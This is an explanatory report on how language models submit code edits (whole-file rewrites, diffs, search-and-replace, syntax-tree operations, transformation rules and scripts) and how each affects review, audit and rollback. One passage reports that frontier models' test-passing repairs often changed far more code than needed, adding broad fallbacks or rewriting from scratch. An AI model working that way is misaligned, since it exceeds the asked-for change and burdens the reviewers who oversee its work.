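# Structured Edits and Direct Code Editing by Language Models: Which Changes Are Easier to Audit, Review and Undo

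## What are structured edits, and how do they differ from editing code directly?

A structured edit changes software through one of a set of predefined operations. The author of the change picks an operation and fills in its details, and a program carries it out. A familiar example is the code editor command that renames a function everywhere it occurs. In a direct edit, the author writes the new code, as a whole file or as a list of altered lines, with no restrictions on what it contains.

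Programmers have long used both structured edits and direct editing, but the choice matters more now that language models often write the code and the people who review it are short of time. Ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude writes 90% of Claude's own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that after companies adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions.

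### How a change reaches the main code

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads files, makes an edit, runs a command, looks at the result and picks its next step. The prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model make up its harness. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that every one that lets the model choose its own steps can read, search, edit and execute code.

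Most teams keep their code in a version-control system, usually Git, which stores every recorded version of each file. A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions. A pull request is a proposed change, with its diff and a description, that needs checks and approval before it joins the main code. Some of the checks are automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they catch only what somebody thought to test. The other main check is code review, in which a second person, or sometimes a model, reads the diff and approves it or asks for changes. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. The survey was sponsored by a company that sells AI code review.

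A diff tool treats code as lines of text. A compiler treats it as a syntax tree, a set of nested units in which a file contains functions, a function contains statements and a statement contains expressions. Take this line of Python:

```
scaled_x_test=scaler.fit_transform(x_test)
```

The line `scaled_x_test=scaler.fit_transform(x_test)` can be treated as text or as a tree. As text, it is 42 characters. As a tree, it is an assignment with two branches: the name `scaled_x_test`, and a call with an object (`scaler`), a method name (`fit_transform`) and an argument (`x_test`). Adding spaces around the equals sign changes the text but not the tree. Most structured edits to code depend on the tree.

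### One bug, from the freest form to the tightest

The line above contains a mistake that occurs in real code. Machine-learning programs often rescale their numbers first, using a scaler, an object that learns typical values (a median and a spread, say) from the training data and then applies them. The method `fit_transform` does both steps, while `transform` only applies values already learned. Test data should go through `transform`, because `fit_transform` would relearn the values from the data meant to provide an independent check. The fix is to delete the four characters `fit_`, though how a model expresses that deletion depends on the edit format, the notation in which it submits changes. Suppose the line is in a function named `scale` in a file named `prepare.py`.

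A whole-file rewrite gives the model the most freedom. The model writes out all of `prepare.py` again with the line corrected. If it copies everything else exactly, the reviewer sees a one-line diff. If it also drops a comment or tidies some spacing, the diff includes those changes too, and the reviewer has to decide whether they matter.

A textual patch contains only the altered part. As a unified diff, the commonest notation, it looks like this:

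```
@@ -12,4 +12,4 @@
     scaler=RobustScaler()
     scaled_x_train=scaler.fit_transform(x_train)
-    scaled_x_test=scaler.fit_transform(x_test)
+    scaled_x_test=scaler.transform(x_test)
     return scaled_x_train, scaled_x_test
```

The top line gives the position and length of the passage, the minus marks the old line, and the plus marks the new one. Few formats show a single bug fix better, because the reviewer sees the mistake, the correction and, just above them, the training line where `fit_transform` is correct. Many agents submit the same content as a search-and-replace pair, which consists of an old string and a new one. A tool looks for an exact match for the old string and reports an error if it finds none or more than one. Rombaut found a version of this method in 5 of the 13 agents. Both notations are still direct edits, since the new text can be anything.

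With a syntax-tree operation the model names a unit of the program and says what should happen to it. Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *CODESTRUCT*, at Amazon Web Services, gave agents an editing tool with three operations: insert, replace and remove. For the scaling bug the model would submit something like this:

```
operation: replace
target:    prepare.py::scale
new code:  (the function, with the corrected line)
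```

The tool parses the file, finds the function by name, fits the new code to the existing indentation and parses the result again. It writes the file only if the function exists and the new version has no syntax errors. Otherwise it returns an error. The reviewer can therefore be sure that nothing outside `scale` has changed and that the file is still valid Python. But these checks don't show whether the code inside `scale` is right. The model has retyped the whole function and could have altered any line of it, and the file would still parse with `scaler.transform(x_train)` in the wrong place. The reviewer most likely reads the same diff in the pull request as before.

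GumTree, an algorithm that compares two syntax trees, describes their differences in finer operations, which insert, delete, update or move single nodes. It would describe the fix as one update to the node that holds the method name. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) uses a hybrid scheme. A parser divides a file into classes, functions, branches and loops so that an edit can address one such block, but the program that applies the edit does plain text search and replacement.

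Named refactorings are even more constrained. A refactoring changes the structure of code and is meant to preserve its behaviour, so no refactoring can make this fix, which has to change behaviour. The nearest candidate, Rename, would rename the method and every call to it, including the correct call on the training data. *Beyond Text Editing* (Pulo, 2026), from the database company MongoDB, proposes a wider vocabulary that includes operations that do change behaviour. `AddParam` gives a function a new parameter and adjusts all its callers, which doesn't change what the program does. `MakeCond` makes chosen statements run only under a condition, which usually changes what the program does. Pulo would like every operation to be labelled by whether it changes behaviour, but suspects that no general procedure can determine this. An operation for "call a different method here" would fit the scheme,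 but somebody would have to write it first.

A transformation rule consists of a pattern and its replacement, and a program applies it wherever the pattern matches. The scaling bug comes from Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026), in *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, who give a rule for it in the notation of Comby, a search-and-rewrite tool. With its placeholders renamed for clarity, the rule is:

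```
match="scaled_x_test=:[scaler].fit_transform(:[data])"
rewrite="scaled_x_test=:[scaler].transform(:[data])"
```

The parts in square brackets are metavariables, placeholders that stand for any piece of code. Comby copies whatever `:[scaler]` and `:[data]` match in the first line into the second, so the rule works for a scaler of any name and any argument. The variable on the left must be named `scaled_x_test`, so the rule does not fix the same bug in a file that calls it `x_test_scaled`.

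A third metavariable on the left would fix this, but the rule would then also match the training line and stop the scaler from learning its values. Allain and colleagues show a pattern that broad, `$LHS = $OBJ.fit_transform($ARG)`, in a rule for another tool, ast-grep. It does no such harm there because the rule is meant to convert the input's number format on every call. The Comby rule distinguishes test data from training data only by a naming convention. A reviewer of the rule has two short lines to read, fewer than in the patch, but also has to work out what else in the codebase the rule matches and what it should match but misses. That is harder than reading the lines, and reviewing the patch doesn't require it.

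The tools also differ in what a placeholder, or metavariable, can match. Comby's metavariables match strings, with limited handling of brackets, comments and quotation marks, so Comby cannot always distinguish a variable from a function call. In ast-grep, each metavariable must match a complete node of the syntax tree.

A transformation script, or codemod, is a program that rewrites other programs. In *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) at Meta had a model write such scripts from examples. Each script was a Python function that takes in a syntax tree and returns another, and the study found the scripts more precise than direct rewriting by the same model. A script for the scaling bug could check whether the same scaler had already learned its values earlier in the function, which is much closer to the real mistake than a variable's name.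 However, the reviewer has to read a program, which averaged about 34 lines in that study and may have bugs of its own. Scripts are structured edits only in a loose sense, because they run mechanically but can change the tree in almost any way.

At the tight end is the typed change to a configuration. The scaling bug has no counterpart there, since the mistake is in code and not in a setting, so a different case has to serve. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, takes its instructions from files in a format named YAML. Under the practice known as GitOps, teams keep those files in Git and a controller makes the running system match them, so merging a pull request changes what runs. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, built a tool in which the model never writes any part of such a file. To run five copies of a service it fills in a form:

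```
kind:       Deployment
name:       api-gateway
field_path: spec.replicas
new_value:  5
reason:     (free text)
```

Fixed code finds the resource by kind and name, uses a parser to locate the first and last character of the old value, and swaps in the new one. Every other character, including comments and spacing, stays the same. If the target is missing, the tool makes no change. If several resources match, it picks the one specific to the environment if it can, and otherwise makes no change and lists the candidates. The reviewer always sees a one-line diff. The guarantee doesn't cover whether five is the right number, which Davineni leaves to the human who approves the pull request. The first version handles only single values of a few kinds, such as copy counts, memory limits and software versions.

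### Reviewing, auditing and undoing are separate matters

Calling a form of editing "safer" can mean that it improves reviewability, auditability or rollback. Reviewability is how easily a person or program can judge whether a change is right before accepting it. Auditability is how well someone can establish afterwards what changed, what made the change, why, and with what effect. Rollback means returning a system to its state before the change.

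A form of edit can make changes easier to audit, review or undo while doing little for the other two. Cline, an agent in Rombaut's study, saves the state of the files in a separate Git repository after each tool call. This makes even the least constrained edits easy to roll back, but it doesn't help anyone understand them. OpenHands, another agent in the study, keeps a permanent record of each event in a session, which is useful for an audit but of limited help to a reviewer with ten minutes to read a large diff. The Comby rule is an excellent audit record when stored with its date and the list of files it touched. But if it touched 300 files, the reviewer still has to either trust the two-line rule or read 300 changes.

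Of the three properties, researchers make the most claims about reviewability but measure it the least. Cummins and colleagues call their scripts "easy to inspect, debug, and validate", but they measured how accurately the scripts worked, not how easy they were to review. Allain and colleagues list explainability among the benefits of rules, but their metrics also cover the rules and their output, not people reading them. Pulo more cautiously writes only that human review "might also be easier". *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026), on models that revise text and code through explicit edit programs, expresses a similar hope but warns that a structurally valid edit can still be wrong in meaning.

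### Four properties that are supposed to help

The case for structured edits rests on four properties: a scope known before the edit runs, the same result on every run, a way to reverse the edit, and a stated intent. Not every kind of structured edit has all four, and an ordinary patch under version control has some of them.

An edit's scope is known before execution if a reader can tell what the edit may touch before it runs. A field change can touch only one value, and replacing `prepare.py::scale` can touch only one function. A rule's scope is less certain. Its text determines what kind of code will change, but the number of places depends on the codebase, and finding that number takes a trial run. Davineni's tool includes a preview step that returns the actual diff without publishing anything, and only a second step opens the pull request. A finished patch also has an exact scope, but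 nothing restricted what the model could change while writing it, so the reviewer has to read the patch to confirm limits that a more restricted form of edit would have guaranteed.

The second property, producing the same result on every run, belongs to the step that applies an edit. Given the same file and the same field change, Davineni's code produces the same diff. When Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the whole file instead, 97.6% of its attempts were correct, but on 6 of 83 tasks, five attempts at the same request gave a mix of correct and incorrect results. Nearly all those tasks concerned a single file, so the rate is rough. The comparison also tests only how the tool applies a change, because the tool was given the correct field change as its input. In ordinary use, a model has to produce that change and may produce a different one on another run. Allain and colleagues set their models' randomness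 to zero but note that this does not guarantee identical output.

An inverse is an operation that undoes another. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, make this part of the design. They treat a program as a starting expression *e*₀ plus a sequence of edits δ₁ to δₙ:

*e* = (δₙ ∘ … ∘ δ₁) *e*₀

In one map-making system, a model turns a request such as colouring precincts by vote share into a few small edits that set the layer type, data column and colour scheme. The software blocks any output that could not become a valid edit. It records each edit in a history, so the user can undo or redo edits one at a time, just as with changes made by mouse.

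Rules are harder to reverse. Swapping the two lines of the Comby rule turns `transform` back into `fit_transform`, even on lines that were correct before the rule ran. Undoing the rule therefore requires a record of which lines it changed. Davineni's field change also lacks information needed to undo it, because it contains the new value but not the old one. In both cases Git has the missing information, but it can reverse a direct edit just as well.

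The software enforces some statements of an edit's intent but not others. It enforces an operation name like `AddParam`, so if the operation works as designed, the edit adds a parameter. The `reason` field in a field change is unenforced free text, as is the title that Allain and colleagues gave their rule, `robust_scaler_test_transform`. A change manifest, a record attached to an edit that gives its reason and predicted effects, is also unenforced unless something later compares the predictions with what happened. A model can write a plausible reason for a bad change as fluently as for a good one, here or in an ordinary pull request description.

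## Does the format in which a model submits an edit make it easier to check?

Before anyone reviews a model's edit, a program has to find the right place in the file and put the new code there. The edit format determines how the program finds that place and whether it can detect a mistake. The format has much less effect on what the reviewer reads, and often none.

### How a program finds the place to edit

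When a model rewrites a whole file, the program overwrites the old one without searching for the text to change, so the edit always applies, but anything the model failed to copy is lost. *Edit formats*, part of the documentation for the open-source coding agent Aider, describes this method as simple but says it can be slow and costly, because the model returns the entire file to change a few lines. Long rewrites can also be cut off. Davineni at first limited each answer to 4,000 tokens, the word fragments models read and write, but the main test file was about 9,300 tokens long. The limit cut the rewrites short, so Claude Sonnet 5 appeared to get 2.4% of its edits right when the true figure was 97.6%.

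A search-and-replace edit fails if the quoted text is missing or occurs more than once. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* requires an exact match, including whitespace, so one wrong space makthe edit fail. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) derives the search text from known correct edits, which rules out copying mistakes. In one set of 97 edits, 11 still failed, all because the search text matched several places.

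Programs that apply a unified diff differ in how much they rely on its line numbers and on the unchanged lines around the edit. The standard tool, GNU patch, starts at the stated line and looks nearby for the surrounding text, and its "fuzz" setting lets it ignore some of that text. Models often get the line numbers wrong, so Aider's version of the format omits them. The sample patch in OpenAI's developer guide *Apply Patch* also omits them. In that sample, the file contains `fib(n - 1)` but the patch specifies `fib(n-1)` for removal, so a program that required an exact match would reject the patch because the spacing differs.

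A line-numbered edit, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", doesn't include the text it replaces. If somebody has added an import at the top of the file since the model read it, the program overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, by the security researcher Can Bölük (_can1357, 2026), proposes giving the model each line with its number and a two- or three-character code computed from the line's content. The model cites these tags in its edit, and the program rejects the edit if the content no longer matches. In Bölük's own test, on bugs planted in the React codebase, the tags matched or beat search-and-replace for most of the 16 models. OpenAI's patch format did worst for nearly all of them, and Grok 4 got that format wrong 50.7% of the time.

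An edit addressed to a named unit of the syntax tree still applies after lines shift or the code is reformatted, because the program looks the unit up by name. But a name can match more than one unit. Two classes in a file may each have a `load` method, and in Python a property's getter and setter share a name within the same class. Formats that only insert and replace functions can't change imports, global constants or class attributes, so *SWE-Tester* (2026) uses search-and-replace instead.

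### Visible and silent failures

When the target of an edit can't be found, the best outcome is an error message, because the agent can read it and try again. It is worse if the edit is applied in the wrong place without an error. Althoubi (2026) measured both outcomes in *Look Before You Leap*, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi specified the correct result of each edit in advance, wrote the edit in several formats, and then changed the file by shifting lines or altering indentation.

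| Format | Correct in an undisturbed file | Correct in a disturbed file | Silently wrong in a disturbed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace, exact | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, ignoring whitespace | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, approximate match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, GNU patch | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line range | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

The 99.1% figure measures the damage once a file's lines have shifted by one, not how often such shifts happen, and Althoubi tested only nine edits written by a real model. Edits addressed by function name did badly for a different reason. Even in undisturbed files, 12.7% of them changed another function with the same name. A class-qualified name such as `User.load` would avoid some of those collisions.

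The program that applies the edit matters too. When Althoubi let exact search-and-replace use the first of several matches instead of rejecting the edit, 2% of the edits were applied incorrectly without an error message. Approximate matching was fairly safe for a single change but misplaced 39% of edits that changed two places at once.

Davineni found a higher rate of silent errors with diffs that a model had written. Of 415 unified diffs from Claude Sonnet 5, a strict program accepted almost none, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. A program that ignored the line numbers and required a unique match for the text applied 67.5% correctly and misplaced none. GNU patch with fuzz applied 96.4%, but 14% of those came out wrong without the program reporting an error. That share was 20% when it also ignored whitespace.

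The files being edited can explain why that result differs from the zero in the table. Althoubi began with correct diffs of ordinary Python. Nearly all of Davineni's edits were to one Kubernetes file that describes many services, and similar settings probably recur across those services. Such repetition can also mislead a reviewer. If a higher memory limit is applied to the wrong service, the few unchanged lines shown in the diff may look just like the ones around the right service.

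A stricter program can prevent most of this. Althoubi's version accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quoted text and beats the next-best candidate by 20 points. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits to disturbed files, compared with 98% for loose matching, so the agent would have to retry far more often.

### Diffs that follow the structure of the code

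*To Diff or Not to Diff?*, by researchers at Nanjing University and Alibaba, examines whether models write better edits when the format follows the blocks of the code. The team trained three open models of 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on each format and tested them on four sets of Python tasks. They scored each model by the share of tasks in which its answer passed the tests.

The 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, did worse with ordinary diffs than when it rewrote the whole code, where it averaged 57.1%. With diffs located by line number and no surrounding lines, it averaged 14.1%, and printing line numbers in the input raised that only to 31.1%. Diffs located by at least three lines of surrounding text reached 54.4%. The team attributes the remaining gap to the way ordinary diffs fragment code, since a piece can begin in the middle of one loop and end in the middle of another,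 and models have been trained on little code like that.

BlockDiff, the first of the team's two formats, avoids such fragments. To prepare a training example, a program computes an ordinary diff and expands each changed region to the smallest enclosing block, such as a loop or a branch. If that block's text occurs elsewhere in the file, the program adds neighbouring blocks, and then the parent block, until the text is unique. It also merges overlapping regions. The model learns to write the old block followed by the new one. FuncDiff works the same way but doesn't count loops and branches as blocks, so the block is usually a function. If one argument changes inside an `if` statement, the model rewrites the branch in BlockDiff and the function around it in FuncDiff.

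Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 56.0% with BlockDiff and 57.3% with FuncDiff, about the same as with whole-code rewriting. The 14-billion-parameter version did slightly better with both formats than with whole-code rewriting, and the older DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did slightly worse.

The third proposal, AdaEdit, trains a model to choose between a diff and the whole code. For each training example, the team kept whichever was shorter in tokens. The FuncDiff version was shorter in only 19% of the main training set, so the model mostly learned from whole-code answers. On 80 tasks with longer inputs, FuncDiff with AdaEdit solved 40.7% using an average of 482 tokens, while whole code solved 39.8% using 648. That is 26% fewer tokens, a little under the paper's headline figure of more than 30% on long code. AdaEdit chooses the format by length, so it may not choose the one that is easiest to read.

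How the diffs failed matters more for review. Diffs located by surrounding text often failed to apply because the model had quoted lines that occurred more than once. Diffs located by line number almost always applied, but a linter, which scans code for likely errors, then found extensive damage. This was partly because the team's own patch program, designed to tolerate badly formed output, followed the line numbers without checking the surrounding text. GNU patch would have rejected many of those edits. A high rate of successful application is therefore evidence that a format is safe only if the program also checks the text it replaces.

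### Editing functions by name

Kim and colleagues changed how an agent reads code as well as how it edits it. Their system, CodeStruct, pairs editCode, the syntax-checking edit tool described earlier, with a reading tool called readCode. When given a folder, readCode lists the files. When given a file, it returns the full text, or only the names and signatures of the functions and classes if the file is longer than around 10,000 characters. When given a function's name, it returns the complete function, and the agent can then pass the same name to editCode.

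The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects on GitHub, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. The comparison agent edited by search-and-replace.

| Model | Solved, text editing | Solved, CodeStruct | Failed edits per task, text editing | Failed edits per task, CodeStruct | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 0.85 | 0.10 | −19.5% |
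| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | 1.13 | 0.25 | −32.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | 0.91 | 1.09 | +40.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% | 0.91 | 0.22 | −12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | 13.0 | 10.2 | −17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | 14.2 | 12.0 | −38.1% |

For GPT-5 the gain is six tasks out of 500, which could be chance. GPT-5-nano ended 233 of the 500 tasks with an empty patch, meaning no valid change to the code, when it used text editing, but only 36 when it used CodeStruct. Its failed edits rose from 459 to 551. Kim and colleagues explain that the model now found the right function and kept attempting edits, where before it had stopped. Qwen3-8B also produced fewer empty patches with CodeStruct, 138 instead of 179, but solved no more tasks.

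The editing tool doesn't account for all of CodeStruct's gains. When the researchers removed the structured reading tool, readCode, and kept the structured editing tool, editCode, GPT-5-mini fell to 56.8%, below its score with plain text tools, and Qwen3-32B fell to 8.2%. They attribute Qwen3-32B's drop to a mismatch, since the agent still expected to look code up by name. The models are also old by now, and stronger ones may make fewer of the copying mistakes that CodeStruct prevents.

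### What reaches the reviewer

Neither study had reviewers check the changes. The studies measured passed tests, failed edits, tokens and cost. Reviewers also can't see the submission format in an ordinary pull request. If a whole-file rewrite, a search-and-replace pair and a replacement of `prepare.py::scale` all produce the same corrected file, Git shows the same one-line diff for all three, because it compares files and doesn't record how the model submitted the edit.

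A format can still help the reviewer indirectly by keeping stray changes out of the file, but the evidence suggests that the model matters at least as much. When Davineni asked for whole-file rewrites, the small model Gemini 3.7 Flash produced diffs that averaged 921 lines, while Claude Sonnet 5's averaged about two, the minimum for replacing one line. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines 530 repairs by five frontier models that passed the tests but changed far more than they needed to. In 64% the model had added broad checks or fallbacks, and in 63% it had solved the task from scratch instead of patching the fault. A format that replaces whole functions allows both. In tests on Qwen2.5-Coder models, asking the model to preserve existing code consistently reduced the unnecessary changes.

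Line counts are an imperfect guide to the reviewer's work. *PAFT* (2026) found that human annotators' judgements of patches agreed better with AED, one of the study's measures of needless rewriting, than with simple measures of patch size.

The format could matter more when the reviewer is a model, since a team can show it a change in any format. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models apply, reverse and write diffs. Larger models did best with search-and-replace on most of these tasks. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a model notices that a change is wrong, and a model can apply a diff perfectly without noticing.

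### What survives for an audit

An auditor can look at records that the reviewer never sees. In the tool that OpenAI documents, each request from the model has an identifier, a file path and a type (create, update or delete). Updates and new files also come with a diff. The developer's program can ask for approval, apply the change and report it as completed or failed. The auditor needs this report as well as the request, because in the guide's example the model's request already has the status "completed" before the program has applied anything.

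Direct edits also leave logs like these, so logging is not an advantage of structured editing. Kim and colleagues describe their edits as "explicit and traceable", but they counted failures by searching logs for error messages, and the same search worked on the text-based agent. Structured editing does give each target a stable name, such as `SQLDeleteCompiler.as_sql`, which still identifies the function after the lines around it have moved. An auditor can use that name to list every attempt to change the function, including failed ones. Git can trace a function's history without structured edits, but only through committed changes.

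Failures also need to be visible for the log to be accurate. If an edit silently changes the wrong location, the log still shows the intended target and marks the edit as successful. Storing the resulting diff beside each operation would let an auditor detect the mismatch.

### When a second model applies the edit

In some tools, the main model writes a sketch that contains the changed code and leaves out most of the rest, and a smaller model merges it into the file. According to Bölük, the code editor Cursor trained a 70-billion-parameter model for this job. Morph's *Fast Apply* advertises a 7-billion-parameter model with 98% accuracy. If that figure is per merge, one merge in fifty goes wrong.

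Splitting an edit between two models is attractive mostly because it saves time and money, although it can also improve accuracy. In *Cascaded Code Editing*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 write sketches and a specially trained 14-billion-parameter model merge them. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 editing alone, the pair scored 11.1% higher on Aider's benchmark, took 13% less time and cost 19% less.

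A merging model can, however, apply something other than what the first model proposed. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the sketch correctly redefined two methods, `tree_map` and `tree_filter`. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, without special training, made those changes but dropped or wrongly edited `tree_andmap` and `tree_ormap`, which should have stayed unchanged. With training on more than 118,000 examples, the share of merges that exactly matched the correct file rose by an average of 40.9 percentage points. *AiXapply* (2026), which also presents small models trained for merging, still describes this step as "often brittle".

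A reviewer who approves the sketch has therefore not approved the change to the file. The reviewer needs to read the diff computed after the merge, which would reveal a dropped function. An auditor can check a search-and-replace operation by running it again on the old file and confirming that it produces the new one. A merge by a model may come out differently the second time, so the log has to keep the sketch, the version of the merging model and the resulting file.

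## Is one transformation rule easier to review than all the changes it makes?

When a model makes a single change, the reviewer reads much the same diff whatever the edit format. Transformation rules and scripts could save reviewers more work, because one short rule or script can produce hundreds of changes. If reviewers can establish that the rule or script is correct, they may not need to read most of those changes.

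Cummins and colleagues made this argument for language models in October 2024. They thought reviewing and testing "every piece of code an LLM touches" was too much work, so they proposed having the model write a transformation script that people would review once. Engineers had written such scripts by hand for many years, and the new idea was to have a model write them. The experiment at Meta did not include reviewers, so the saving in review effort is inferred, mostly from the scripts' length.

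### How the model writes the script

The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, received three pairs of small Python programs that all showed the same kind of change, and described the change in plain English. It could revise this description up to ten times, because the first version often left out edge cases. Then it wrote a Python function to make the change on a syntax tree. A test program ran the function on ten pairs, including the three the model had seen. If the function crashed or produced the wrong output, the model received the failing case, explained the failure, and used the explanation to write a new version. The loop ended when the function got all ten pairs right, or after 50 rounds.

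The researchers tried this on 16 transformations. The simplest turned `x + 0` into `x`. Others merged nested `if` statements, deleted unused variables, unrolled loops, or replaced a handwritten dot product with a call to PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Each transformation had 30 examples: ten that the model could use, ten hidden ones, and ten that should be left unchanged. The 480 example programs averaged 11 lines. For comparison, the same model rewrote the other programs directly after seeing ten examples of each transformation.

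| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes a script | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Model rewrites the code | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of outputs that were identical to the expected program. An output that worked but differed from the expected one counted as wrong, so the 0.60 for direct rewriting may understate how many rewrites worked. Recall is the share of programs needing a change that the method changed at all, correctly or not. Direct rewriting changed all of these programs, while the scripts missed some.

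When the model wrote scripts, seven of the 16 transformations had perfect scores on both measures. The weakest scripts, which turned loops containing a condition into Python list comprehensions, had a precision of 0.73. The model also needed more attempts for harder transformations, averaging 1.5 for the arithmetic ones and 11.8 for the group that included the PyTorch replacements.

The gap in precision between scripts and direct rewriting has probably narrowed since 2024. In the study, direct rewriting improved with model size. Smaller versions of Llama needed more attempts to produce a script, but their finished scripts worked about as well as the large model's. Current models are much stronger than any of these, and Claude Sonnet 5's whole-file rewrites were nearly always correct in Davineni's test, although that was a different task. Accuracy may therefore be a weaker reason to use scripts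 now. The argument that scripts are easier to review doesn't depend on this gap, because a reviewer of direct rewrites still has to find the few bad ones among the good.

### Counting the lines

The scripts averaged 34.4 lines. A reviewer who checks *n* direct rewrites of 11 lines each reads 11*n* lines. A reviewer who reads the script and then checks *s* of its outputs reads 34.4 + 11*s*. The two amounts are equal when

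*n* = *s* + 34.4/11 ≈ *s* + 3.1

Reviewing the script therefore takes less reading if it makes at least four more changes than the reviewer samples, so with ten samples it must make at least 14. For 1,000 changes, the reviewer would read 11,000 lines of direct rewrites, about 76 times as many as the roughly 144 lines in the script and ten samples.

These figures overstate the script's advantage, because the 11 lines are the length of a whole program and a reviewer with a diff can skip the unchanged parts. If each change takes up only two lines of diff, the break-even point moves to *s* + 17.2. At 1,000 changes, the script still requires far less reading, 54 lines compared with 2,000. But scripts grow as their authors add special cases. One script at Spotify reached 20,000 lines. Even at 11 lines per change, it would have to make more than 1,800 changes before reading the script was shorter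 than reading the changes.

Ten samples may also be too few. Suppose a script gets 5% of its changes wrong. A random sample of ten will contain no errors 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a reviewer who then approves all 1,000 changes lets through about 50 mistakes. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, the reviewer needs 59 samples, or 683 lines including the script. If the error rate is 1%, the reviewer needs 299 samples and reads about 3,300 lines, which is less than a third of the original 11,000 but far more than the 144 needed for ten samples and the script. Sampling works much better on bad scripts. For one that fails 27% of the time, like the weakest group in the study, ten samples would include at least one error in 96% of cases.

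A reviewer who checks only a sample of the changes can't find places that the script should have changed but didn't. The reviewer has to look for those separately, for instance by searching the codebase with a looser pattern and checking the matches the script didn't change.

Counting lines this way ignores that some are harder to read than others. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for engineers who submit changes for review, says that a 200-line change might be fine in one file but would usually be too large if spread across 50. By that standard, a line count understates the work of reading 1,000 scattered changes. On the other hand, the five-hundredth copy of the same edit needs only a glance, though the reviewer may have stopped paying attention by the time an odd one comes up.

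Lines of a script take longer to review because the reviewer has to think about code that isn't on the screen. Even `x + 0 → x` takes some thought. In Python, `True + 0` gives the number 1, but the rule changes it to `True`, which prints differently. A reviewer who samples ten outputs is unlikely to see that case, though a careful reader of the rule might think of it. Familiarity with the tool also matters. In *Large-Scale Changes*, Wright reports a rule of thumb at Google that the company's tools for generating changes were worth learning above about 500 edits, and worth using for far fewer if you already knew them. That figure is for making changes, and nobody seems to have worked out the equivalent for reviewing them. The threshold for reviewing would surely be higher than four edits for someone who had never read a syntax-tree script.

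### Rules that only restate the diff

The calculation assumes that one script fits all 1,000 places. The transformations at Meta were well suited to this because the pattern shared by `x + 0` and `y + 0` is obvious, and the model had ten examples to test against. In ordinary work, a developer may have fixed only one bug and want a rule that fixes similar ones.

Allain and colleagues tested that situation with about 2,200 edits made by people, drawn from six datasets. They gave a model the diff of one edit at a time and asked it to write a rule in Comby, ast-grep or GritQL that would reproduce the edit. GritQL, like ast-grep, matches patterns against the syntax tree, but also lets the rule's author add conditions on what a metavariable may match. The prompt included eight sample rules. For Comby, the researchers also tried choosing the eight most relevant samples from a collection of more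 than 1,700, which makes four settings for each dataset and 24 in total.

The three models were GPT-5.4, the open-weight GPT-oss-120B and the small Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 did best overall, and the ranges below cover its four settings.

| Dataset | Edits | Rules that ran | Output matched the human edit | Metavariables in the pattern | Median matches per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused data-science functions (Python) | 43 | 93.0–100% | 46.5–67.5% | 6–13% | 1–3 |
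| ManySStuBs4J, single-statement bugs (Java) | 528 | 83.5–99.4% | 56.4–62.5% | 6–19% | 1 |
| Defects4J, function-level bugs (Java) | 427 | 78.4–100% | 33.6–49.4% | 3–14% | 1–3 |
| BugsInPy, function-level bugs (Python) | 559 | 68.2–100% | 11.8–54.1% | 3–11% | 1–2 |
| PyMigBench, library migrations (Python) | 605 | 81.2–99.8% | 40.1–57.6% | 3–8% | 2–12 |
| JMigBench, Java 8 to Java 11 | 45 | 73.3–100% | 24.4–60.0% | 7–22% | 1–91 |

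Applicability, the study's term for the share of rules that the tool accepts and executes, is a poor measure of whether the edits were right. GPT-5.4's applicability with GritQL was above 99% on every dataset. Most failures came from formatting, such as an explanatory comment where the notation doesn't allow one, or a missing separator between two ast-grep rules.

The next column gives a stricter measure, the share of outputs whose syntax tree was identical to that of the human edit. These percentages seem to leave out rules that never ran, since the 67.5% in the first row is 27 out of 40, and three of the 43 rules had failed. Few outputs with a different tree were correct. The researchers examined 36 of them by hand and found one that behaved like the human edit. They also ran the projects' own tests where they had them, and in the best setting 17.9% of the non-matching outputs passed. So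 on most datasets, even the strongest model failed to reproduce the one edit it was given about half the time.

The last two columns matter more for review. The metavariable ratio is the proportion of a pattern's tokens that are placeholders. If each name, symbol and placeholder counts as one token, the pattern in the Comby rule for the scaling bug has eight tokens, two of which are placeholders (`:[scaler]` and `:[data]`), so its ratio is 25%. The ratios for GPT-5.4's rules were mostly between 3% and 13%. Its rules were longer than GPT-oss-120B's in all 24 settings and had a lower metavariable ratio in 19. Its rules for the Java version migrations reached an average of 285 characters in one setting, with a ratio of 7%.

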